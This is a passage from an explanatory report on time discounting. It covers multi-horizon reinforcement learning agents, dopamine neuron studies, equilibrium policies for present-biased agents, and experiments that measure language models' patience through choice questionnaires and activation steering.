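A comparison agent had the same heads but acted on the exponential value from a single fixed γ. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The gain therefore came from learning the extra values as an auxiliary task, which is something the network learns to predict alongside its main objective. All the heads share one internal description of the game, so errors at every horizon help to improve it. Across all 60 games, the comparison agent scored higher than Rainbow on 39 and lower on 18.

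Atari was also a poor place to look for a benefit from hyperbolic discounting. The games are stable and repetitive, and their main source of randomness is that the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. The agent's settings may have distorted its discounting too. Fedus and colleagues list ten heads, a largest discount factor of 0.99 and k = 0.01. They capped the factor because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. Stopping the integral at a largest factor γ_max multiplies the weight at delay t by γ_max^(1/k+t), which adds an exponential decline to the hyperbola. If the hyperbolic agent used the listed settings, a reward 100 steps away had about 18% of the weight of an immediate one, before any error from approximating the integral with a sum. The intended hyperbola gives 50%, and exponential discounting at 0.99 gives 37%. The hyperbolic agent would have been less patient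 than the exponential agent, so the result is weak evidence of how a truly hyperbolic agent would play.

In Pathworld, capping the largest discount factor at 0.99 instead of 0.999 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

### Many horizons in the brain

The idea of combining learners that discount exponentially came from attempts to explain animal behaviour. Kurth-Nelson and Redish modelled an animal as a set of "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor γ and table of values. The animal chooses by pooling the values that the micro-agents give to each action. When the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is the k = 1 case above, and the pooled choices show hyperbolic discounting.

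The simulated animal's discounting was checked with a procedure used on real animals. The experimenter fixes one reward and its delay, then varies the delay of a second reward until the animal chooses both equally often. If the first delay is then increased by one second, an exponential discounter will still choose both equally often when the second delay is also increased by one second. For a hyperbolic discounter, the increase needed depends on the sizes of the rewards, so if the second reward is twice as large, its delay must increase by two seconds. The simulated animal followed the hyperbolic pattern. With 200 micro-agents the fit to a hyperbola was almost perfect, and the main results held with as few as ten.

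The micro-agents needed separate tables to produce non-exponential discounting over a chain of states. When they kept their own discount factors but shared one table, discounting became exponential again. Each step replaced their different exponential values with the average, so the table no longer recorded which part of the value came from the patient micro-agents.

Recordings from dopamine neurons offer some support for this account. These cells fire when a reward, or a signal of one, is better than expected, much as the prediction error in temporal-difference learning rises. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They measured how strongly each of 50 neurons responded to each odour.

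An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbola did. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away therefore keeps about 38% of its value at one standard deviation above the mean and about 2% at one below. The researchers also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which the mice travelled along a virtual track to a reward. A neuron's discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45), which suggests that the horizon is partly a property of the cell. An earlier study had found hyperbolic curves in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the value of immediate rewards because it delivered them unexpectedly, which provokes unusually large responses.

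A second group, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), published similar findings at the same time in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. Mouse dopamine neurons differed both in how steeply they discounted future rewards and in how they responded to reward size. The group used 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how large the coming reward might be and when it might arrive. The sample was only 43 neurons from six mice. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a related pattern in rats. Dopamine signals discount future rewards at different rates in different parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives these signals.

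The horizons may also adapt to circumstances. Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay from their task and found that the neurons' discount factors fell, as they would if the cells had adjusted to shorter waits. Removing the shortest delay should have raised the factors, but the increase was not statistically significant. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account by the institute where much of the research took place, describes how a mouse could use the same map to meet different needs, giving more weight to small, quick rewards when it is hungry and waiting longer when it is well fed.

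None of this establishes that animals discount hyperbolically because they add up these signals. The mice in the odour task waited for a reward and did not choose between a smaller one sooner and a larger one later. Masset and colleagues also found no correlation between a neuron's discount factor and how the mouse's anticipatory licking changed with delay. Sousa and colleagues did find a link between licking and the reward time they decoded from the whole population of neurons. That is evidence that mice use the timing information, but it doesn't show how they weigh early rewards against late ones.

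### Weights that depend on the state

In the algorithm of Fedus and colleagues, the researcher chooses fixed weights for the heads. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the agent learn the weights and made them depend on its state.

The agent keeps ten tables of values, each with its own discount factor γ, ranging from 0.5 to 1. The factors below 1 give horizons, defined as 1/(1 − γ), of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 steps. A small network called a gate takes the current state as input and gives each table a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average value, Q_mix, and sometimes explores at random.

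Each table learns from its own discounted update, but the gate's update has no discount factor γ. The gate adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q_mix in the current state and the reward plus the expected Q_mix in the next state. The combined value, Q_mix, therefore estimates total reward, even though most of the tables discount heavily.

Masset and colleagues give one reason to use short horizons when experience is limited. A far-sighted estimate based on little experience includes many chance rewards from the distant future, which can obscure a dependable reward nearby. In this case, the agent discounts later rewards to reduce noise, not because it prefers earlier ones.

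Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three grid tasks in succession, for 4,000 episodes each. The first task was to collect 40 scattered rewards, the second was to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the third was to reach a jackpot that disappeared after a time limit and gather eight small rewards. Agents with a single discount factor did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps on the first task and 128 steps on the third. On the second, any horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well.

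Over ten runs, the adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 points on each task, close to the best single-factor agents. It always learned to reach the jackpot but was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards. In the last task, the gate settled on one of the three best-performing factors in four runs, and in five it put more weight on factors that perform worse on their own.

The method removes the need to choose γ by hand, but Samiei and colleagues still set a separate learning rate for each task and restarted exploration whenever the task changed. These choices gave the agent a lot of help in detecting that it needed a different horizon. The researchers tested the method only with tables of values, not neural networks, and did not compare it with other ways of adapting the discount factor.

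### Why many horizons need not produce present bias

Each head is time-consistent on its own. In the same choice between a prize of 10 and a prize of 14 one round later, the 14 is worth more under a head with discount factor γ when 14γ exceeds 10, which means γ above 0.714. If the earlier prize is s rounds away, the difference in value is γ^s(14γ − 10), which has the same sign for every s.

The difference in value between the two prizes shrinks as they move further away, though, and it shrinks much faster under impatient heads than under patient ones. This is how a sum of consistent values can produce a reversal. With k = 1, the average of γ^s(14γ − 10) over all discount factors is −3 when the 10 is immediate, −0.33 when it is one round away and +0.17 when it is two rounds away. The patient heads therefore determine the choice only when the prizes are distant.

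The reversal requires the agent to act on the sum and to use the same weights at every step. The comparison agent in the Atari experiment learned values over all ten horizons but acted on only one of them, so its discounting was exponential.

An agent can also act on all its heads and stay consistent if it updates their weights, as the agent in the previous section updated its prior over hazards. After every safe step, it multiplies the weight on each γ by γ, then rescales the weights so that they still average 1. With k = 1, the weight on each γ after n safe steps is (n + 1)γ^n. This agent waits for the 14 as planned, while an agent with identical heads that keeps the original weights takes the 10.

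More generally, an agent can use values at several horizons to infer when rewards will arrive. A single value combines a reward's size and delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after two steps and a reward of 0.9 after one step are both worth 0.81. A second head with γ = 0.5 distinguishes them, valuing them at 0.25 and 0.45. With enough heads, an agent can recover the expected reward at each delay and apply any discount function, including an exponential one.

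Masset and colleagues tested this on a simulated track of 15 states. They gave a neural network the values learned under up to three discount factors and trained it to output either the reward's delay or its hyperbolic value. The network did both reliably with several factors, but not with only one. In their model, the values affect behaviour indirectly, as input to another part of the agent that selects actions.

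A gate that depends on the state makes the agent's choice harder to predict. Suppose an agent has heads at 0.5 and 0.9, puts a weight of 0.6 on the patient one, and must choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 14 that comes one round later. One round before the choice, it values the 14 at 8.2 and the 10 at 7.4, so it plans to wait, and with the same weights it would carry out the plan. If the gate lowers the patient head's weight to 0.4 once the 10 is within reach, the 14 is worth only 9.24 and the agent takes the 10. The undiscounted target used by Samiei and colleagues does not train the gate to favour early rewards for their own sake, but a poorly trained gate could still behave this way. An experimenter would need to test the trained agent with the same two rewards at several delays, because its discount factors alone do not show whether its preference will reverse.

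## How learning algorithms handle plans that their later selves will not follow

An agent whose preferences reverse can handle its plans in three ways. It can precommit, choosing the best plan by its first preferences and binding itself to that plan. It can replan at every step, as a naive player does, starting on the plan that now looks best and expecting to finish it. Or it can choose the best action given what its later selves will actually do, as a sophisticated player does. In the earlier example with prizes of 5, 10 and 14, the agent that precommits gets 14, the naive agent gets 10 and the sophisticated agent gets 5.

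A policy of the third kind is an equilibrium policy, or Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, in which no self can gain by changing only its present action while the later selves follow the policy. When the decisions soon end, such a policy is easy to find by working backwards from the last one, but it is much harder to find when they go on indefinitely.

### A problem with two states

*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) uses a small problem in which the three ways differ. In state B, the agent receives a reward of 17 and moves to state A. In A, it can travel, which gives no reward but always takes it to B, or linger, which gives a reward of 2 but takes it to B only half the time. The agent has β–δ weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

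Let V_A and V_B be the values of being in states A and B at the next step, with rewards after that step discounted by δ alone. Since βδ = 0.4, travelling is worth 0.4V_B and lingering is worth 2 + 0.4 × (V_A + V_B)/2, so lingering is better when V_B − V_A is less than 10.

The difference in value between the two states depends on what the later selves do. If they always travel, the states are worth 37.8 and 47.2, a difference of 9.4, so the present self prefers to linger. If they always linger, the states are worth 31.4 and 42.1, a difference of 10.7, so the present self prefers to travel. Neither rule is therefore an equilibrium. If the later selves choose by flipping a fair coin, the states are worth 35 and 45, a difference of 10, so the present self is indifferent and flipping a coin is an equilibrium.

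| How the agent acts | What it does in A | Value by its first preferences | Value discounted by δ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first plan | Lingers once, then always travels | 19.00 | 36.0 |
| Follows the equilibrium policy | Flips a coin each time | 18.00 | 35.0 |
| Replans at every step | Always lingers | 16.71 | 31.4 |

The replanning agent does worst by both standards. Each time it lingers, it expects to travel from the next step on. It would have done better by never lingering, which is worth 18.89 under its initial preferences.

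Foresight helps here only when β is between about 0.47 and 0.53. Below that range, always lingering is an equilibrium, so the sophisticated agent behaves like the naive one. Above it, all three agents always travel.

### When the three ways agree

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out when an agent can ignore these distinctions. They let the weights change with the agent's age, writing d^k_t for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

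d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but the ratios between them must stay fixed. Strotz's theorem is the special case in which the weights depend only on delay. When the ratios stay fixed, precommitting, replanning and following an equilibrium policy all give the same value.

The method of Schultheis and colleagues meets this condition because their agent updates its estimated chances of survival as time passes. The agent may still act differently as it ages. In one simulation where it could spend or invest its income, it spent at first, when the risk of an early end was high, and invested once it had survived for some time. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but the agent's original plan already included the switch.

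To find the plan, they derived a continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation:

h(t)V(x, t) = max over actions u of [R(x, u, t) + expected rate of change of V].

Here V(x, t) is the value of state x at time t, R is the rate of reward and h(t) is the expected hazard. A neural network represents V, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. The method gave plausible policies in two simulated tasks, but the programmer must supply a model of the environment. Schultheis and colleagues do not prove that the training converges, and they expect the method to be slow when the state space is large. *Being serious about non-commitment* studies the harder continuous-time case, in which each self restarts its discounting from its own date, and looks for an equilibrium among the selves.

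When an agent's later selves won't follow its plans, replanning at every step can leave it with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything later. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step, the agent plans to collect at the next one because the reward will be larger, so it never collects anything.

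The same problem has exactly two equilibrium policies. In one, the agent would collect only at odd-numbered steps, and in the other only at even-numbered ones. Each self collects unless the next one will. The first policy earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter considered this ambiguity another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

They also proved that replanning does little harm when the weights are nearly consistent. Measured by the first self's weights, the loss is at most about the sum of the differences between successive selves' weights, over the period that matters to the first self. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function are therefore harmless. The bound is weak for a strongly present-biased agent, because its successive selves' weights differ a lot.

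Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and if rewards in the far future matter little enough. Their policies are deterministic but can depend on the whole history, including the number of steps taken. The two-state problem has equilibria of this kind. The agent can linger in A on odd-numbered steps and travel on even-numbered ones, or the reverse. Starting in A, these policies are worth 18.58 and 18.89 by the first self's preferences, so both are better than the coin-flipping policy.

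Under the better one, the agent starts on a travelling step and returns to A every second step, so it never lingers. It avoids lingering because, if it lingered and stayed in A, its next self would linger too.

### Learning the plan made at the start

Precommitment is the easiest of the three to learn under β–δ discounting. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proved that the best plan consists of one rule for the first step and the ordinary exponential policy afterwards. From the first self's point of view, every later reward carries the same extra factor β, which has no effect on how those rewards compare with each other. Only the first choice weighs an immediate reward against later ones. Its value is

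Q_βδ(s, a) = (1 − β)r(s, a) + βQ_δ(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and Q_δ is the value of taking action a and then following the best exponential policy.

Eshwar's algorithm learns one table for each of these values, and he proved that both converge to the correct values. He tested it on a shop that can hold two items, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. When the shelves are empty, the learned plan is to order one item on the first day and two on any later day.

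The proof concerns the values, but it does not guarantee that the agent follows the plan. To follow it, the agent must use the first table once and the exponential table from then on. If it went back to the first table every day, it would keep ordering one item while planning to order two tomorrow, as a naive player does. A program can avoid this just by recording whether the first step has passed, whereas a person might need a savings club or a deadline.

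### Learning an equilibrium policy

The algorithm of Eshwar and colleagues was the first to search for an equilibrium policy under β–δ discounting without a model of the environment. It makes two kinds of update. One estimates W, the β–δ value of each action if the agent follows its current policy afterwards. If the agent receives r now and r′ at the next step, where its estimate is W′, the target for W is

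r + δW′ − (1 − β)δr′.

W′ includes r′ at full weight because the next self does not discount it. The present self discounts r′ by β, and the last term corrects for this.

The other update makes an action more likely if its W is higher than the policy's average in that state. It compares present actions while holding later behaviour fixed, as the definition of equilibrium requires. A standard policy-gradient method instead adjusts the policy to raise the value at the start, including the effects of using the same policy later. It therefore tends towards a policy that the first self would like every self to follow.

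Eshwar and colleagues compared the two methods on another version of the shop problem. The gradient method learned to restock to two items every day. When the shelves start empty, the first self values this policy at 1,228, but that self could get 1,235.5 by ordering only one item today and leaving its later selves to restock fully. A manager who reasoned this way every day would get 830.5. Over several runs, the new algorithm found three equilibrium policies, worth between 1,040.5 and about 1,064.

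The value estimates provably stay bounded, and if the estimates and the policy both converge, the policy is an equilibrium. The proof does not establish that they converge. Ordinary value learning relies on a Bellman update that brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and nobody knows of such an update for equilibrium values.

Policy iteration is a standard method that repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it. In the two-state problem, the best response to always travelling is to linger, and the best response to always lingering is to travel, so the method would alternate between them forever.

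Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, make the responses less abrupt by adding a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. If the agent discounts steeply enough, their version of policy iteration converges at an exponential rate to a unique equilibrium of the modified problem. With weaker discounting, it can fail to converge. In their two-state example, it cycles between two policies, even though the modified problem may have only one equilibrium.

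A smaller bonus brings the modified problem closer to the original one, but convergence is then guaranteed only if the agent discounts more steeply. This limits how far the result applies to cooperation, which depends on agents giving substantial weight to later rewards.

Even an algorithm that always converged might give unpredictable results, because there can be many equilibria. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a model of economic growth by Krusell and Smith in which the game between a β–δ consumer's selves has a continuum of equilibria. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore learn different policies.

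### Which future each value head evaluates

The multi-horizon agent of Fedus and colleagues acts on a true hyperbolic value only if all its heads evaluate the same policy. They do in the paper's equations, because the next action in the Bellman equation for each discount factor γ comes from one shared policy, π.

The description of the training is less clear. Fedus and colleagues report using standard Q-learning, which updates each value towards the reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. With several heads, the best next action could be the one with the highest value under the head being updated, or the one with the highest weighted sum across heads, which the agent would take. The paper does not specify which. The accurate results in Pathworld don't show which one was used, because the agent makes only one choice there and has no later action to predict.

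The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can take a prize of 5.2 now, or wait and choose at the next step between 10 immediately and 14 one step later. If it waits, it will take the 10, because the 14 will then be worth only 7. At the start, the 10 is worth 5 and the 14 is worth 4.67. Waiting is therefore worth at most 5, so the agent should take the 5.2.

If every head uses the action that the agent would really take next, they all evaluate taking the 10. Their average is 5, and the agent correctly takes the 5.2. If learning of this kind converges, each action is the best one given the agent's later behaviour, so the agent is sophisticated and its policy is an equilibrium. Learning might not converge, as in the two-state problem.

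If each head uses its own best next action, the heads with γ above 0.714 evaluate waiting for the 14 and the others evaluate taking the 10. Waiting then appears to be worth

∫₀^0.714 10γ dγ + ∫_0.714^1 14γ² dγ ≈ 2.55 + 2.97 = 5.52.

The agent passes up the 5.2 and takes the 10 a step later. No policy is worth 5.52, because that figure counts the 14 for the patient heads and the 10 for the impatient ones, and the agent can take only one of them. Even a naive player would avoid this mistake, since it values waiting by its best single plan, which is worth 5.

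With β–δ weights, only the head at γ = δ includes rewards after the immediate one, so the heads can't conflict over future actions. If that head uses its own best next action, the weighted sum is exactly Eshwar's value for the first step, and an agent that acts on this sum at every step is a naive player. If it instead uses the action the agent will actually take, the agent is sophisticated once learning settles.

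Cao and Wang group the work of Fedus and colleagues with methods that mainly compute precommitment policies. But their agent applies the same weights again at every step and nothing binds it to its first plan, so this grouping doesn't describe how it acts. The agent could be sophisticated or could overvalue its future even more than a naive player does, depending on which next action the program used in its updates.

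## What choice tests show about the time preferences of language models

Programmers designed how the agents in the last two sections discount, but no programmer specifies how a language model should value money at different dates. Researchers therefore estimate its discount function from its stated choices, as they would a person's. Some studies find language models less patient than people, and others find them more patient. Researchers also disagree about whether the models discount exponentially or hyperbolically. Much of the conflict arises because the same model can look patient in one question format and impatient in another.

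### How choices reveal a discount function

Each choice between a payment today and a larger one later puts a limit on how steeply the chooser discounts. The Kirby task, a widely used questionnaire, has 27 such choices. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives $80 today or $85 in 157 days as a typical one. Under hyperbolic discounting, the $85 is worth 85/(1 + 157k) today, where k is the discount rate per day. This equals 80 when k is about 0.0004, so taking the $80 implies a higher k and waiting implies a lower one. Choices with different thresholds narrow the range of k.

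Neither people nor models answer with perfect consistency, so researchers often treat choices as partly random. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, assumed that the probability of choosing the sooner reward is

V_s^(1/μ) / (V_s^(1/μ) + V_l^(1/μ)),

where V_s and V_l are the discounted values of the sooner and later rewards and μ measures noise. When μ is near 0, the chooser almost always takes the reward with the higher value, and when μ is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. Goli and Singh then looked for the discount rate and the μ that made the observed choices most likely.

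This method estimates a rate for whichever curve the researcher assumes. To find out which curve is right, the researcher needs to ask about several delays. Suppose someone values $2,000 in a year the same as $1,000 now. An exponential discounter with this preference in effect demands compound interest, so the amount must double every year and reach $32,000 for a five-year wait. A hyperbolic discounter demands simple interest, an extra $1,000 for each year, and would need $6,000 in total for the same wait. The curves are hard to tell apart at short delays. For a one-month wait, the exponential discounter would need $1,059 and the hyperbolic one $1,083.

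To detect present bias, a researcher has to delay both rewards by the same amount and see whether the preference changes. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes pairs of questions that do this. One question finds the smallest immediate payment that a person prefers to $6 in a week, and the other delays both payments. If the person accepts $4.50 when it is immediate but insists on $5.50 when it isn't, the $1 difference divided by $6 gives a present bias of about 0.17. An exponential discounter would give the same answer both times. A test in which neither reward is immediate can't detect a β–δ player's present bias, because β reduces both values by the same factor.

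### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Goli and Singh tested the 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to choose between 1,000 tokens (an imaginary currency) in one month and a larger amount 1 to 36 months after that, with annual interest of 5% to 200%. They posed the questions in 22 languages and shuffled the order of the options. They kept the earlier reward a month away so that present bias would not affect the results.

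Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, regardless of the interest offered. No standard discount function describes choices based only on the delay. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose the later reward only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year, so a reward a year away kept about a third of its value. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the rate to between 120% and 150%. The human studies they used for comparison all found rates below 100%. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also reports that every model tested discounted more steeply than people in choices involving up to $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years.

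Newer models gave the opposite result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the low discount rates mentioned earlier by giving the Kirby task to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. To make the studies easier to compare, the table converts their estimates into the weight on a reward six months away, using the curve that each study assumed.

| Chooser and test | Weight on a reward six months away |
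|---|---|
| People, Kirby task | 30% |
| People, studies cited by Goli and Singh | over 70% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 56–61% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 64–67% |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, Kirby task | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby task | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, search for its switching amount | 23% |

GPT-4 is less patient than the people in Goli and Singh's comparison studies but more patient than those who took the Kirby task. Whether a model counts as patient depends partly on the human study used for comparison. The Kirby task involves small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

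The last two rows describe the same model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took each Kirby choice and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 choices, with a median k of 0.018, above the human figure of 0.013. When it reasoned step by step, it switched on only 10. In one of the other 17, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this present bias, but the smaller payment was always available today, so the answers could equally reflect steep discounting at every delay.

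Stronger models are better at using the information in a question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the smaller payment every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, chose it about half the time and mostly picked whichever option was listed first.

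Without a deadline, however, even some strong models had no settled preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment almost every time when it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 usually chose it in either position. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models' choices, including those of several models that reason before answering, did not vary in an orderly way with the delay or the extra money for waiting.

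Newer models may also be more like people without being more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models six questions on which people's preferences depart from standard economic theory. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Differences between generations may therefore explain some of the conflicting results, but not why Qwen3-4B looked both more and less patient than people.

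### Changing a model's patience

Instructions can change some models' answers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices. Each choice was between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 down the list. The model had to name the first question at which it would wait. A switch to waiting at 14 cents, for example, implies a discount factor between 0.7 and 0.75 over the three-week difference.

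Before asking the questions, the researchers told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The average discount factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. Some other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. The two responsive models were also more willing to wait in the role of a finance minister and less willing in an imagined disaster. But the task has only one pair of dates, neither of them immediate, so it can't measure the shape of the discount curve or present bias.

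Wording also affects how language models answer questions about risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the risk attitudes of 12 models from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer. The models rejected options that were plainly worse than another, but their estimated preferences changed with the prompt.

Researchers can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers the model computes internally, a method called steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern that raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Adding the pattern at a somewhat higher strength made the model's writing worse.

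Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, steered models' attitudes to risk. They compared the models' internal activity on prompts that elicited cautious and adventurous answers, and found a direction in that activity that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Steering a model towards risk seeking lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. The correlation is the opposite in people, among whom the more risk-averse tend to be more patient.

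The result makes sense if the models treat a delayed payment as one that may never arrive, since a risk-averse model would then avoid waiting. Goli and Singh's data fit this idea, because GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the gap between the two payments grew. Steering might instead change something simpler, such as how much weight a model gives the larger number, which would also make it favour both risky lotteries and delayed payments.

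### The disagreement over exponential and hyperbolic curves

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether language models discount exponentially. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the amount that a model valued the same as $1,000 now, and calculated its discount weights from these amounts. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola's advantage grew with model size. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that language models, unlike people, discount exponentially.

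Both findings could be right for different models, but there are reasons to doubt the hyperbolic one. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so it is weak evidence about models in general. The offers also stopped at $30,000, which is too low to measure some exponential discounters at long delays. An exponential discounter that needs $2,000 to wait one year needs $32,000 to wait five.

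The curve might also reflect how a model does arithmetic. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, one calculated that getting 20 cents instead of 18 is an 11.1% return over three weeks, then divided by three to get 3.7% a week, which is simple interest. A model that required a fixed weekly return would appear to discount hyperbolically at every delay if it calculated the return this way, and exponentially if it compounded. An experimenter could test this explanation by stating the compound interest rate in each question and checking whether the curve changes.

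A hyperbolic discount curve can give the future very little weight. With k = 1 per month, a reward five years away has less than 2% of its immediate value, compared with about 55% under exponential discounting of 1% a month. The hyperbolic fit alone therefore does not imply that larger models give considerable weight to the future, though *Utility Engineering* takes it as a sign that they do.

### Recalled experiments and imaginary rewards

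Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human impatience, and they may be imitating it. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to explain its answer, it wrote that it had no use for money and had modelled a typical person. It cited Laibson and described people as hyperbolic discounters. Its switching point had been question 7 on one occasion and question 5 on another, and it attributed the difference to chance.

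The explanations that models give for their choices are weak evidence of how they chose. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B sometimes argued for the immediate payment and then chose the later one.

The study that found exponential discounting offers better evidence, which counts against simple recall. The models reproduced several known effects of wording on people. They were more patient about large amounts than small ones, treated gains and losses differently, and responded when the question spelled out that choosing one payment meant getting nothing at the other date. They did not show the decimal effect, in which people wait more readily for amounts with odd cents, such as $20.37, than for round ones. A model that only repeated published findings should have discounted hyperbolically, because hyperbolic discounting is among the best-known results in the field. The missing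 decimal effect is weaker evidence against recall, because few texts discuss it.

The researchers suggest that associations between words produce these effects. In the models' internal representations, large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. This is a correlation, and showing that these representations cause the choices would require an experiment that altered them.

Role-play is another test of recall. Kirby's original study found that heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply as other people. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and reason step by step, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, often giving the patient's recovery as the reason. It seems to have drawn on stories about recovering patients instead of Kirby's result.

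The rewards are also imaginary. This matters little in people, and *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) supports its title with laboratory, field and online experiments. But people can answer hypothetical questions by drawing on experience of spending money and waiting for it, which a language model lacks. The prompt also often leaves unclear whose preferences the model should express. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to act as a survey participant and edited the conversation so that it appeared to have agreed, while *EconEvals* (2025) has the model choose on behalf of a user. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose or answered that they had no preferences. If the question doesn't specify whose preferences to express, small changes in wording can easily change the answer.

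The evidence is strongest for prompt wording, because researchers have varied the wording while keeping the model the same. Recall and imaginary rewards help explain why wording has so much influence, but researchers have not yet separated the effects of the two.

### What the answers predict about a repeated game

How an annual discount rate affects cooperation depends on the time between rounds. If GPT-4 really valued a reward a year away at a third of its immediate value, then rounds a year apart would mean δ ≈ 0.33 in the running game, too low for grim trigger to deter defection. Rounds a month apart would mean δ ≈ 0.91, well above the threshold of 1/2. When rounds are seconds apart, as they can be in a computer experiment, discounting for delay is negligible and the chance of another round matters far more.

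Present bias could matter even when rounds are short, because β reduces the value of every later round, however soon it comes. But an immediate reward is hard to define for a model that receives only points, especially if the experimenter adds them up at the end. A model's preferences between imaginary dollars today and next month may not carry over to such points.

Even among people, different measures of patience agree only moderately. In the comparison of the United States and Japan, the discount rate k from the Kirby task correlated at −0.34 with willingness to wait in another question. A model's questionnaire score probably predicts its behavior in a game even less well, because that behavior also depends on what the model predicts the other player will do.

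Choice tests are more useful for checking whether a model can take a horizon into account. The models that respected every deadline showed an ability they would need to respond to the stated chance of another round. The tests also reveal biases that could distort a game experiment. If a model favours the first option in a list, always putting "cooperate" first could make it look patient.

As with people, choices made at a single date can't show whether a model abandons its plans. Most choice tests start a new conversation for each question, so the model has no earlier plan to keep or break. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer by analysing how long models keep waiting over several turns. A model that stops waiting may have intended to stop then, so the experimenter would also need to ask for its plan at the start and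 compare that plan with what it does.

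## How much cooperation players aware of their present bias can sustain

Two sophisticated β–δ players can cooperate in the running game, but they need more long-run patience than exponential players. Each foresees that its later selves will feel the same temptation to defect it feels now, so cooperation lasts only if every self prefers to cooperate when its turn comes.

### The threshold for grim trigger

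Suppose the other player follows grim trigger. Cooperating in every round is worth

1 + βδ + βδ² + … = 1 + βδ/(1 − δ),

while defecting is worth 2 now and 0 afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + β).

If δ is the probability of another round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the condition means that the players must expect at least 1/β more rounds.

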